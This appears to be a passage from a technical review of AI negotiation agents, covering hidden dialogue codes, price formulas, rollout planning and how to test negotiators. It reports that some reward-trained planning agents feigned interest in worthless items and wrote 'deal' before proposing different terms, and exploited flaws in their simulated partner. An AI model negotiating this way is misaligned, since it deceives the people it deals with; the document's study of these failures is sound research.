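He et al. wrote their agent's moves by hand, and the short list left out details such as free delivery. Later researchers had a network learn its own set of moves from recorded dialogues. Others kept the moves simple, used a formula to set every price, and had a language model write the messages. Both designs keep the bargaining separate from the wording, but the first still learns its strategy from rewards, while the second fixes it in advance.

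### Fifty hidden codes

Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, returned to Deal or No Deal and gave each message one of 50 numbered codes. A good code predicts the partner's next message and the division the players would probably agree on if they stopped talking after this message. It doesn't have to help reproduce the message's wording.

During training, the software tries all 50 codes for each message and keeps the one that best predicts what followed. The network making these predictions receives only the codes, so they must contain any information about the earlier messages that the predictions require.

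When the agents had two books, a hat and two balls to divide, one code produced both "i can give you the hat and 1 ball" and "i would like the books and a ball". Both sentences propose the same deal, though the first names the partner's share and the second names the speaker's. In a simpler version that skipped the separate step of learning the codes, the first sentence shared a code with a sentence in which the speaker demanded the hat.

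Two more networks, the chooser and the writer, use the finished codes. The chooser picks a code based on the conversation so far and the agent's private values. The writer turns the code into a sentence, with the earlier messages as context. The writer does not receive the agent's values, so it relies on the code to determine what to ask for.

Choosing a meaning before the words made the imitation model less likely to use stock replies. In 1,000 simulated dialogues between this model and one without codes, the model with codes sent messages like "deal" or "ok" 245 times, compared with 815 for the other. Of the different messages the model with codes wrote, 60% did not appear in the training data, compared with 18% for the other model. The model with codes also contradicted itself more often (23 times against 11), for example by writing that it needed the hat and then offering to give it away,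 though this affected about 1% of messages.

### Training only the choice of code

Yarats and Lewis then compared three kinds of reward training. One updated every network, one also mixed in imitation updates as the 2017 work had, and one updated only the chooser. For each, they plotted the best reward among versions whose perplexity on human dialogues stayed below a given limit. Updating only the chooser raised the reward while the language stayed close to human usage, whereas updating every network reached high rewards only with poor language.

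The agent also repeated itself less, sending the same message more than once in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for the agent that mixed reward and imitation updates across all its networks. But this count excludes demands repeated in new words, which the 2017 agents often made. Since one code can produce several sentences, an agent could choose the same code every turn without adding to the count. The drop is therefore good evidence that the wording became more varied, but weak evidence that the bargaining became softer.

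In 1,415 conversations on Mechanical Turk, people negotiated with one of the agents or with another person, then rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. These are the results without planning:

| Agent | Score | Language rating | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word, imitation | 5.30 | 3.56 | 3.96 |
| Word-by-word, rewarded | 6.01 | 3.52 | 3.99 |
| Hidden codes, imitation | 5.42 | 3.68 | 3.07 |
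| Hidden codes, rewarded | 6.26 | 3.60 | 6.52 |
| Person | 6.64 | 3.85 | 6.36 |

Reward training improved both agents' scores with people, by 0.71 points for the word-by-word agent and 0.84 for the one with codes. The rewarded agent with codes scored 0.25 points higher than the other rewarded agent, but this difference is less certain. If the conversations were spread evenly, with about 200 for each kind of partner, and scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, a gap would need to be about 0.6 points to be statistically significant. The language rating of the rewarded agent with codes was also only 0.08 higher. Ratings barely fell for either agent after reward training, so people did not notice much of the damage to the word-by-word agent's language that would be expected from its perplexity.

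Yarats and Lewis do not report agreement rates, so the effect on walkaways is unknown. If their scores count failed negotiations as zero, the rewarded agent with codes must have reached a deal in at least 63% of its negotiations, because no deal is worth more than 10 points. But the scores may leave failures out. When He et al. paired people with each other, 78% reached a deal. At that rate, an overall score of 6.64 would require both sides to average about 8.5 points per deal, whereas people in that test earned about 7. The agent's conversations also doubled in length after reward training, which could reflect a patient search for a good trade or a refusal to compromise.

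### More codes, and a test for damaged language

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi gave the agent many more possible moves. They tried two kinds of hidden action on Deal or No Deal. A categorical action consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, or about 10 trillion combinations. A Gaussian action is a list of 200 numbers that can take any value. Both kinds of action have to help reproduce the message itself, unlike Yarats and Lewis's codes.

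Reward training again changes only the choice of action. The agent makes one choice per message instead of one per word, which makes it easier to credit early moves. With a discount of 5% per step, a demand made five agent messages before the end still gets 77% of the final adjustment. The 2017 method applied the discount to every word, so an opening demand could get less than 10%.

Even with the writer fixed, reward training was unstable when the hidden actions were Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent produced lists of numbers unlike any in the writer's imitation training. The writer's output for such lists is unpredictable. Categorical actions worked better, probably because the agent can only recombine symbols the writer was trained on.

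The agent also needed varied initial choices to learn well, because an agent that nearly always picks the same action seldom discovers a better one. The categorical agent's best score was 7.27 with a term that kept its initial choices varied, and 4.23 without it.

To compare reward with language quality, the researchers recorded each agent's average score and perplexity throughout training. Their language-constrained reward curve shows the best score an agent reached at or below each level of perplexity. An agent that scores higher only by damaging its language will do poorly on the part of the curve where the perplexity limit is low. Perplexity is still an imperfect measure of language quality because, as Lewis and colleagues described, a change of strategy can raise it too.

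The next table compares the best categorical agent with a word-level agent, before and after reward training. The last column shows how many different messages each agent used across 200 test scenarios.

| Agent | Perplexity | Score | Agreement rate | Different messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, imitation | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Hidden actions, imitation | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
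| Word-level, rewarded | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Hidden actions, rewarded | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level agent earned slightly more using only five messages. It had learned to insist on the hat and the ball until its partner gave in, even though its training included one imitation update for every four reward updates. The agent with hidden actions had no imitation updates during reward training, yet its perplexity rose much less and its messages became more varied.

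Zhao and colleagues conclude that the second agent found new strategies instead of exploiting the partner's weakness. They saw it ask about preferences and vary its offers, but also insist on key objects. In both dialogues they print for this agent, it asks for everything of value to it, the partner objects, and it repeats the demand in different words. The partner then accepts, and the agent scores 10 both times.

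The averages also suggest hard bargaining. If they count failed negotiations as zero, the agent's points per deal rose from about 6.5 to 8.4, close to the word-level agent's 8.8. The partner was a fixed imitation model, and the researchers did not test either agent with people. The 87% agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent would reach deals with people, because the 2017 agent agreed about as often with its training partner but much less often with people.

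### Hidden plans for large language models

*Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to Llama 2, a large language model, without changing its parameters. Before each message, a small planner reads the model's internal summary of the conversation and outputs 64 numbers. The system converts these into two artificial "words" and places them before the conversation, which changes what the model writes. The researchers first trained the planner to leave the model's behavior unchanged, then trained it to maximize reward.

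They tested the planner on Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations that includes negotiations, with another language model as the partner and GPT-4 as the judge. The planner raised the average score from 3.24 to 3.59. GPT-4 scored 3.53 in the same role, a difference well within the margin of error. The reward also covered believability and the relationship with the partner, so the experiment did not test what the planner would do if only the agent's own points counted.

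*Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) learned both the hidden moves and how to choose among them from recorded conversations. The planner steered a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. On a persuasion task it succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 57% without the reinforcement learning stage. The tests covered persuasion and emotional support, where the other side has no price to defend, so they are only indirect evidence about bargaining.

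### A formula for the buyer's price

Xia, He and colleagues (2024) tested language models as buyers in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*. The models opened at 81% to 100% of their budget on average, which left little room to bargain. Nearly all of them lost money overall because they often agreed to prices above their budget.

The researchers' remedy, OG-Narrator, sets each offer with a formula:

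price = (0.5 + 0.5 × turn / maximum turns) × budget

A formula sets the buyer's price, starting at half the buyer's budget and rising in equal steps towards the full budget. If the seller asks for no more than the current price, the buyer accepts. Otherwise the buyer offers that price, and a language model writes a sentence to go with it. With a $56 budget and ten steps, the offers would be $28, $30.80, $33.60 and so on.

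Xia and colleagues tested the method on 930 Amazon products with ChatGPT as the seller. The deal rates below cover cases where some price could suit both sides. The last column gives the buyer's profit as a share of both sides' combined profit across all cases.

| Buyer's language model | Deal rate alone | Deal rate with formula | Buyer's share with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 14% | 88% | 285% |
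| Yi-34B | 34% | 90% | 225% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32% | 76% | 180% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 83% | 141% |

The best result came from Phi-2, a small model not trained for conversation. On its own, it completed only 47 of the 930 negotiations without a formatting error, compared with 890 with the formula, so the result was evidently due mostly to the formula.

A share above 100% means that the seller lost money overall. ChatGPT was selling below cost, and the buyers closed 66% to 88% of the negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. For Phi-2, about 746 of the deals could have suited both sides. If it had bought all of those products exactly at cost, its total profit on the paper's scale would have been 746. Its actual profit was 2,016, so at least 63% of it came from sales that a sensible seller would have refused. Xia and colleagues describe the ChatGPT seller as vulnerable.

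The buyer's offers rise whatever the seller does, so a seller that knew the formula could refuse every offer until the last turn and get nearly the whole budget.

*ASTRA* (2025) also calculates offers, but adapts them to the partner's behavior. The agent looks for signs of how the partner is behaving, then generates possible offers with a linear programming solver, which finds the best option within a set of limits. It follows tit-for-tat, answering concessions with concessions. In simulations and tests with people, it adjusted to partners who became greedier or more generous, which a fixed schedule cannot do.

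### Setting prices for freight

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed a formula for brokers who hire trucking companies, known as carriers. The broker wants a low rate and the carrier a high one. Each offer follows

offer = minimum + (round / 10)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

where β is 3 divided by the percentage gap between the minimum and the target rate. A small gap gives a large β and quick concessions, because there is little to gain by holding out.

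Suppose the minimum is $2,000. If the target is $2,020, the gap is 1% and β is 3, so by round 5 the broker has conceded 79% of the gap and offers about $2,016. If the target is $2,150, β is 0.4, and by round 5 the broker has conceded only 18% of the gap and offers about $2,027.

Market prices can change the target during a negotiation, and the recalculated offer may then be lower than the previous one. With a target of $2,020, the round 2 offer is about $2,012. If the target then rises to $2,150, the formula gives about $2,007 in round 3, and a carrier would probably see the lower offer as bad faith. The system instead finds the first whole step on the new curve that at least matches its last offer and continues from there, so it offers about $2,015. If it has already offered more than a new, lower target, it repeats its last offer.

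The researchers ran 105,000 negotiations on invented loads with five scripted carriers, ranging from cooperative to barely willing to concede. Savings range from 0 at the broker's maximum rate to 1 at its minimum, and are averaged over completed deals only. The fourth column multiplies this average by the agreement rate, so failed negotiations count as zero.

| Broker's rule | Agreement rate | Savings per deal | Overall savings | Retreats per negotiation |
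|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β, firm | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.477 | 0.074 |
| Fixed β, steady | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.473 | 0.165 |
| Fixed β, quick to concede | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.460 | 0.262 |
| Tit-for-tat | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.462 | 0 |
| New formula | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.449 | 0 |

The new formula produced no retreats, as Nguyen and colleagues had proved, but it had the lowest agreement rate and the lowest overall savings of the five. Avoiding retreats may be worthwhile despite this with real carriers, who remember bad faith, but the scripted carriers did not punish retreats.

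A smaller experiment compared the formula with an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, that chose its own prices. The model reached a deal in 69.6% of negotiations and the formula in 64.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The formula saved more per deal (0.690 against 0.642), so their overall savings were almost identical. The model closed 32.9% of negotiations with the most stubborn carriers, compared with 4.4% for the formula. The model retreated 2.64 times per negotiation, but its instructions deliberately omitted any rule against retreating.

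In a third experiment, GPT-OSS-20B played the carriers, and the formula's agreement rate rose to 75.8%. The rate may have risen only because the model was less strict about walking away than the scripted carriers had been. The broker sent template messages instead of using a language model, so none of the experiments tested the proposed combination of a formula that sets the price and a language model that writes the message.

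### Control over prices and room for strategy

A formula makes it easy to check why an agent offered a certain price, and it always gives the same price in the same circumstances. Nguyen and colleagues add that a carrier can't manipulate the formula into offering a bad rate by hiding instructions in a message, since the message text isn't one of its inputs. Another part of the system still has to extract the carrier's price from the message correctly.

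Hidden codes have few of these advantages. Code 17, for example, has no name, and a developer cannot tell what it will propose without reading the sentences it produces. Yarats and Lewis's method protects the language from degenerating, but its codes are much harder to inspect or limit than a hand-written move such as counter(price=245).

Liu and colleagues object that systems like OG-Narrator "remove the agent's autonomous strategic agency" by having an outside component do the bidding. They trained a buyer to choose its own prices, and training alone nearly eliminated offers above its budget.

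The objection is convincing when the outside component is a fixed schedule. OG-Narrator cannot open lower with a soft seller or stop raising its offers when the seller is about to give in, and the freight formula lost nearly every deal with the most stubborn carriers. But the objection doesn't apply to separation in general. Yarats and Lewis's chooser is separate from the writer and still learns its strategy from rewards, and it earned at least as much with people as the agent that learned everything together.

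Fixed rules can also beat a learned strategy when training goes badly. He et al.'s rule-based agent closed far more deals with people on the Craigslist task than their agents rewarded for price. A developer without a realistic training partner may therefore do better with fixed rules.

Software can enforce a hard limit while the model still chooses the price. Liu and colleagues' buyer still went over its budget in 0.1% of tests, which would be about 100 times in 100,000 negotiations. Software could block those offers, much as the researchers' own check blocked their seller's sales below cost. A similar check could stop a language model from retreating from an earlier offer, which would remove the formula's clearest advantage in the freight comparison.

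## Simulating the rest of the conversation before speaking

A negotiation agent can test a message before sending it by simulating how the conversation might continue and counting the points it would score. Lewis and colleagues introduced this kind of planning in a 2017 paper and called the simulated continuations rollouts. Of the four agents they tested, the one that combined rollouts with reinforcement learning scored the most points per deal against people but reached the fewest deals.

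### Ten messages and fifty endings

Instead of favoring probable messages such as a stock acceptance, rollouts rank whole messages by the points they should earn. On each of its turns, the agent does the following:

1. It samples 10 candidate messages from its own network.
2. For each candidate, it simulates five endings. The same network writes both sides' remaining messages until one side marks a deal.
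3. For each ending, it finds the most probable division of the objects and multiplies its own points by the probability of that division, so an ambiguous ending should count for less.
4. It averages the five results and sends the candidate with the highest average.

The network can simulate the partner's replies because it learned to predict both players' words. However, it receives the agent's private values but not the partner's, so it has to infer from the conversation what the partner wants.

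Planning changes which message an agent chooses but none of the network's parameters, so a developer can add it after training without making the wording better or worse. When the imitation agent ranked 2,083 human messages as possible next turns, the message the person had actually sent ranked 522nd on average without planning and 844th with it. A random order would put it at about 1,042nd.

### A simulated partner who never leaves

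Suppose the partner has offered a deal worth 5 points to the agent. The agent considers accepting it, asking for 7 points, or demanding 9.

| Message | Points in five simulated endings | Simulated average | What people would do | Average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | All close the deal | 5.0 |
| Ask for 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 6.6 | 70% agree, 20% settle at 5, 10% leave | 5.9 |
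| Demand 9 | 9, 9, 9, 5, 5 | 7.4 | 30% agree, 30% settle at 5, 40% leave | 4.2 |

The agent demands 9 points. The simulation predicts that this demand will earn an average of 7.4 points, but it earns 4.2 with people. The counter-offer or the acceptance would have earned more. The simulation overrates the demand by 3.2 points and the counter-offer by 0.7, and does not overrate the acceptance. Choosing the message with the highest simulated average tends to lead to this kind of error because it favors messages that the partner model overrates over those it underrates.

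In the table, a simulated refusal leads to a smaller deal and never to a walkaway, because the published algorithm does not consider "no deal" as an outcome. A simulated conversation that ends in a quarrel can reduce a message's value only by making the division less certain.

Simulating only five endings per candidate also favors gambles, even when the partner model is accurate. Suppose accepting earns a guaranteed 5 points, and a demand earns 9 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4.5. The demand will look better whenever it succeeds in at least three of its five simulations, which happens half the time. If four of the ten candidates are rewordings of that demand, at least one of them will look better than accepting 94% of the time. More simulations would remove this problem, but they wouldn't correct the partner model's mistakes.

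Adding planning to a reward-trained agent exposes it to the imitation model's mistakes a second time. Reward training has already made the agent favor demands that the imitation model gives in to, so more of the ten candidate messages are such demands. The search then picks the one that the simulated partner accepts most readily. The rewarded network also writes the agent's later messages in each simulation, so the endings are based on the agent continuing to hold out. Reward training may also have changed how the network predicts the partner's replies, because the same parameters handle reading and writing, but the paper did not measure this.

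### Results with people in 2017

These are the results for the two planning agents, with the agent's score first:

| Agent and partner | Overall score | Agreed score | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation + planning, with imitation model | 7.3 vs. 5.1 | 7.9 vs. 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Rewarded + planning, with imitation model | 8.3 vs. 4.2 | 8.8 vs. 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
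| Imitation + planning, with people | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 7.1 vs. 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Rewarded + planning, with people | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 8.0 vs. 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

The rewarded planner closed nearly every negotiation with the imitation agent on very favorable terms, but it reached agreement with people only 57.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the imitation agent. The paper does not report the number of conversations, but that difference would be statistically significant with only about 45 per agent. The planner's conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent, which Lewis and colleagues take as a sign of harder negotiating.

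Planning lowered the agreement rate with people by 4.4 percentage points when added to the imitation agent and by 10.1 points when added to the one trained with rewards, which also fits the idea that the error counts twice.

Even so, planning raised the overall score with people for both agents, from 4.7 to 5.2 for the imitation agent and from 4.3 to 4.6 for the rewarded agent. Reward training lowered the score with or without planning. The imitation agent with planning therefore scored highest of the four with people. Its lead of 0.5 points over imitation alone would need roughly 350 conversations per agent to be statistically significant, so it may be partly luck.

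Planning probably helped because it found better trades. The two sides' combined score per deal was 13.8 points with the imitation agent, 14.5 when that agent planned, and 15.1 with the rewarded planner. One printed dialogue uses the scenario from the start of this report, with a book, a hat and three balls. The person asked for the book and offered the agent the rest, which would have given the person 3 points and the agent 4. The rewarded planner insisted on the book and the hat, and the person took the balls. By insisting, the agent raised its own score to 10 and doubled the person's to 6.

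Across all negotiations, the failures outweighed these gains. The rewarded planner and its human partners together averaged 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the imitation agent and its partners.

### Worthless items and false agreement

Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases in which an agent asked for something worthless to it and later gave it up as if making a concession. In their example, an agent that was trained by reinforcement learning and planned ahead was dividing two hats, four books and a ball with a person. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the books and ball were worth nothing. It offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats, and the person agreed. The agent scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

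The paper describes this as feigning interest and says that the agents learned to deceive. The behavior could mislead a person, but the example does not show that the first request helped. The agent loses no points by asking for worthless objects or giving them up, so a planner that counts only its own points has no reason to leave them out of a demand. Having the agent ask for only the hats from the start would test whether people then agreed less often.

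The agent that combined reward training with planning tended to write "deal" and then propose different terms. This false agreement is easier to trace to planning. Yarats and Lewis saw the same behavior a year later, but only in agents that used rollouts. In one example, the other side offers two hats and the agent answers, "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats".

The simulated partner tends to close the deal after any message containing the word "deal", as people did in the human dialogues, so adding the word to a demand raises the demand's simulated score. Yarats and Lewis note that the tactic works on their models but would frustrate people.

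This may also explain why people in the 2018 tests rated both imitation agents' language slightly lower when the agents planned ahead, even though planning did not change the networks that wrote the sentences. The average rating fell from 3.68 to 3.55 for the agent with hidden codes and from 3.56 to 3.43 for the word-by-word agent. The paper gives no margin of error for these differences.

### More varied candidates

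Ten sampled messages are often ten ways of saying the same thing, in which case the search has little to choose from. Yarats and Lewis used their hidden codes, which group messages by their effect on the conversation, to make the candidates more varied. The agent first picks the most probable distinct codes and then writes one message for each. Here are its average scores against two kinds of opponent:

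| Agent's planning | Opponent without planning | Opponent with ordinary rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 4.91 |
| Ordinary rollouts | 7.81 | 6.57 |
| Diverse rollouts | 8.41 | 7.36 |

The diverse rollouts gained 0.6 points over ordinary ones against the first opponent and 0.8 against the second, both well above the margin of error of 0.19. However, both opponents were models. A wider choice of messages also gives the search more chances to find one whose value the partner model overestimates.

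A printed dialogue suggests the risk of this. The agent with diverse rollouts valued a book at 9 points and a hat at 1, and it asked for both. The other agent, which valued the hat at 6, wrote that it needed "the hat or no deal". The first agent answered, "Then no deal." It gave up the hat two messages later and scored 9, while the other agent scored 10. But it had risked 9 points to gain 1 more, because a person might have left after that answer.

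In negotiations with people, the planning agent with hidden codes averaged 7.45 and the word-by-word planner averaged 6.99. Both beat the reward-trained agents and the human players, none of whom averaged more than 6.64. The planners' conversations were short, averaging 4.9 and 4.4 turns respectively.

The 2018 scores do not show whether planning had stopped driving people away. They cannot be compared with the 2017 scores, because the paper gives no agreement rates or partner scores and its averages may leave out failed negotiations. If failures count as zero, a planner earning 8 points per deal, the best average with people in 2017, would need to reach agreement in 93% of its negotiations to score 7.45. If failures are left out, the word-by-word planner's 6.99 is about the same as the 7.1 points per deal that the similar planner earned in 2017, and the average would not show how many people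 walked away.

### A better model of the partner

The argument so far blames the partner model more than the planning, so planning with a better partner model should lose fewer deals. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their agent looks only one exchange ahead. For each dialogue act it could choose, it predicts the opponent's reply and uses a value estimate from earlier reward training to judge the resulting position. It then chooses with

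probability of an act ∝ probability under the reward-trained manager × exp(expected value / β)

The parameter β sets how much the prediction matters. Yang and colleagues used 0.05, so an act whose expected value is 0.05 higher gets about 2.7 times as much weight. A very large β would leave the reward-trained manager's choices unchanged.

They compared two partner models, one that predicts the reply directly and one that first identifies the opponent's type. The table shows utility against a mix of all seven types, with no deal counted as zero, and the agreement rate against the competitive type alone.

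| Manager | Agreement, mixed | Utility, mixed | Agreement, competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained, no lookahead | 47% | 0.38 | 42% |
| Lookahead, type not identified | 48% | 0.44 | 34% |
| Lookahead, type identified | 56% | 0.47 | 44% |

When the agent looked ahead without knowing the opponent's type, it mostly just became a harder bargainer. Its utility per deal (utility divided by the agreement rate) rose from about 0.81 to 0.92, but it lost more deals with competitive opponents. When it also identified the type, its utility per deal was about 0.84 and it closed clearly more deals. The look-ahead method was the same both times, so the improvement came from the partner model. However, the opponents all followed scripted pricing rules, which makes them much easier to classify than people.

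### Planning close to human play

Another safeguard is to penalize the planner for choosing moves that people rarely make. Researchers at Meta AI and MIT developed this idea for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory, move simultaneously and depend on one another's support. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their method piKL. It plans to maximize

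expected value − λ · KL(planned choices, imitation model's choices)

The KL penalty here applies to the choice of move during planning, whereas a developer who wants to prevent language drift applies it to the wording during training. If the value of each move is fixed, the best plan gives each move a probability proportional to

human probability × exp(value / λ)

In the example with three messages, suppose people accept 50% of the time, ask for 7 points 45% of the time and demand 9 points 5% of the time. With λ = 1, the planner accepts 15% of the time, asks for 7 points 68% of the time and demands 9 points 17% of the time. It averages 5.5 points with people, compared with 4.2 for the unrestricted search and 5.4 for copying people. The penalty prevents most of the damage from a bad partner model, but the planner scores only slightly higher than it would by copying people.

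Jacob and colleagues found larger gains in a version of Diplomacy without messages. At one setting of λ, their agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against copies of that model. With a much weaker penalty for departing from human play, the agent scored about 5% higher than when it planned with no penalty.

The method may also improve the partner model. In chess, an imitation model trained on players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding a search anchored to that model raised this to 54.3%. People plan ahead, so a model that also plans a little can predict them better. Similarly, a simulated negotiator that weighed whether to refuse might be more realistic than one that only copies what people usually write.

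Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined this planning with reinforcement learning to train an agent called Diplodocus. The agent assumes that the other players stay fairly close to human habits, but it applies a weaker penalty to its own departures from those habits. It can therefore model the other players realistically without being restrained to the same degree, as it would be under a single penalty.

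Two versions of the agent played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, with one agent facing six people in each game. They had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. An earlier agent trained only against itself, without human data, had played well with copies of itself but poorly with human-like players.

This is the best evidence that planning can work with real people when it includes a good model of them. But the players could not exchange messages, so the tournament did not test persuasion, false agreement or anything else that depends on language. Cicero, another agent from 2022, played the version with messages. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports that Cicero reached human-level play by coupling a language model with a planning module, and suggests that this works when the structure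 of the game gives enough support. Diplomacy also differs from a sale because an offended buyer can leave, whereas a player who dislikes a proposal stays in the game.

### Tree search and language models

Lewis and colleagues suggested tree search as the next step in 2017, but warned that a conversation can branch in more ways than a game of Go. Ordinary rollouts give every candidate message the same number of simulations. A tree search also tries different replies at later turns, and gives more simulations to messages that have done well so far or have rarely been tried. A large language model usually plays the other side. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) describes such simulations as popular but too slow to be practical.

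Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a related method, nested rollouts, in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*. The software simulates complete conversations, keeps the sequence of moves with the best score, makes those moves more likely and simulates again. At level 2, each step contains a complete level 1 search. In the Craigslist task, the agent is the buyer. The benefit in the table ranges from 0 at the seller's target price to 1 at the buyer's, and no deal counts as 0.

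| Buyer | Deals closed | Average benefit | Benefit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trained planner, no search | 74.5% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Earlier system using tree search | 97.3% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Nested rollouts, level 1 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Nested rollouts, level 2 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In the earlier system, tree search closed more deals but got about half the benefit from each. Rollouts had the opposite effect with people in 2017. Planning makes an agent better at whatever the simulation rewards, which may not be getting a good price. Wang and colleagues describe their own reward as 1 point minus 0.001 per turn for a successful conversation, regardless of price. A buyer with that reward has no reason to hold out for a lower price. It still got most of the way to its target price in about three turns, which suggests that the simulated seller conceded very easily.

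The perfect deal rate is weak evidence about real sellers. The test seller ran on the same language models that the planner used for its simulations, so the planner could simulate its partner almost ideally, much as the 2017 planner could when it faced the imitation model. People took part only by comparing finished transcripts. The paper counts deals reached within the turn limit but does not report walkaways.

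*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) uses a simpler search in a tournament of negotiation programs, because running about 1,000 simulations for each decision would have been impractical. The agent samples possible values for the other side's hidden price limit, starting from that side's last offer. If a buyer has offered $30 and the sampled limits are $32, $37, $41, $46 and $49, a price of $40 has an estimated 60% chance of acceptance. The agent then calculates

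expected value = chance of acceptance × value of the deal + chance of refusal × value of continuing

In the formula, a refusal leads to further bargaining. If the value of continuing doesn't account for the chance that the buyer will leave, the formula will overrate high prices for the same reason the 2017 rollouts did.

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and the University of Maryland, describes the closest modern equivalent of those rollouts. Its language models negotiate repeatedly with the same opponent. On each turn, the agent thinks of five strategies, writes a message for each, simulates how the rest of the negotiation would go and sends the message with the best result. A second language model plays the opponent in these simulations after reading transcripts of earlier negotiations, so its imitation can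 improve with experience.

The method beat the same language model without planning in all 12 comparisons across three models and two games. Variety mattered here too, since the agent did worse in 11 of the 12 when it sampled five messages without first thinking of different strategies. With Google's Gemini model, simulating four candidates used about 11 times as much text as no planning and achieved nearly all of the gain, while simulating ten used about 29 times as much.

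Liu, Wang and colleagues also try to put an upper limit on the reward an agent loses when its model of the partner is wrong. With rewards between 0 and 1, they state that the best plan against the model loses at most the sum of the model's errors over the partner's turns. The correct limit is twice that sum. Suppose a partner accepts one offer 60% of the time and another, equally valuable offer 40% of the time, and the model predicts 50% for both. Each estimate is off by 0.1, but an agent that picks the second offer loses 0.2. If the partner replies three times, errors of that size could reduce the reward by up to 0.6, more than half of the maximum.

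Their partner model is also deliberately biased, with instructions to assume the best outcome for the agent whenever the opponent's response is uncertain. This encourages the agent to try ambitious offers, and any refusal is added to the history that the model is given next time. When a person is selling a used car, there is no next time, and an optimistic guess about the seller's patience repeats the 2017 planner's mistake. The paper reports average rewards against other language models but not agreement rates or walkaways, so it is unclear how many deals were lost because of the optimism.

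## Testing a trained negotiator

An agent's score against its training partner is a poor guide to how it will do with anyone else, and an average score alone does not reveal how many deals it lost. Someone deciding whether to use an agent can test it as follows:

1. Stop training, then test the agent with partners it has not practised against, including people.
2. Include cases in which no deal could suit both sides.
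3. Report the agreement rate, overall score, agreed score and joint points, separately for each kind of partner.
4. Record the agent's opening demand separately from its later concessions.
5. Count repeated messages, repeated demands and false agreements.
6. Run enough conversations to detect the differences that matter, and publish the margin of error.

### Unfamiliar partners

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on exercises from a business school's negotiation courses, using three kinds of pairing. In the first, two copies of the same model negotiated with each other. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96% of the largest possible joint gain in a job negotiation, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of students. In the second, different models negotiated with each other, which produced a ranking of the models. In the third, students negotiated with GPT-5. GPT-5 took 60%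 of the gain in a property sale where only the price mattered, but 46% in a different job negotiation with several terms to trade.

Two copies of an agent share the same habits, so they may agree easily or deadlock in ways that other pairs would not. A ranking based on negotiations between models also doesn't measure human anger, so the tests with people should count most for an agent that will deal with people.

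The people who negotiate with the agent need to be free to leave at any point, unlike those in Lewis and colleagues' test, who had to wait ten turns. They also need something to gain from a good deal. Zhu and colleagues offered students course credit, feedback and a cash lottery. They also chose at random who spoke first. Whoever runs the test should also report whether people knew they were dealing with a machine.

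### Two agents with the same overall score

Suppose two agents each hold 100 negotiations in a game like Deal or No Deal:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 60% | 80% |
| Agreed score | 8 | 6 |
| Overall score | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Partner's points per deal | 5 | 7.5 |
| Joint points per deal | 13 | 13.5 |
| Joint points per negotiation | 7.8 | 10.8 |

A and B have the same overall score, so that measure doesn't show A's 40 failures. A has the higher agreed score because it leaves those failures out. B has the higher agreement rate, but an agent that accepted every first offer would have an even higher one. Joint points per deal are nearly equal, so A is almost as good as B at finding trades. Joint points per negotiation are 3 lower for A, and A's partners bear the whole loss.

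Changing the value of no deal can break the tie between A and B. If no deal is worth −1 point, A averages 4.4 points and B averages 4.6. If it is worth +2 points, A averages 5.6 and B averages 5.2.

The mix of partners also affects the scores. Suppose half the partners were easygoing and half were stubborn. A reached a deal with all 50 easygoing partners but only 10 of the stubborn ones, while B reached a deal with 48 and 32. If 80% of real customers are stubborn, A's agreement rate will fall to 36% and B's to about 70%. If each agent earns the same points per deal as before, their overall scores will be 2.9 and 4.2.

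### Similar results from people and models

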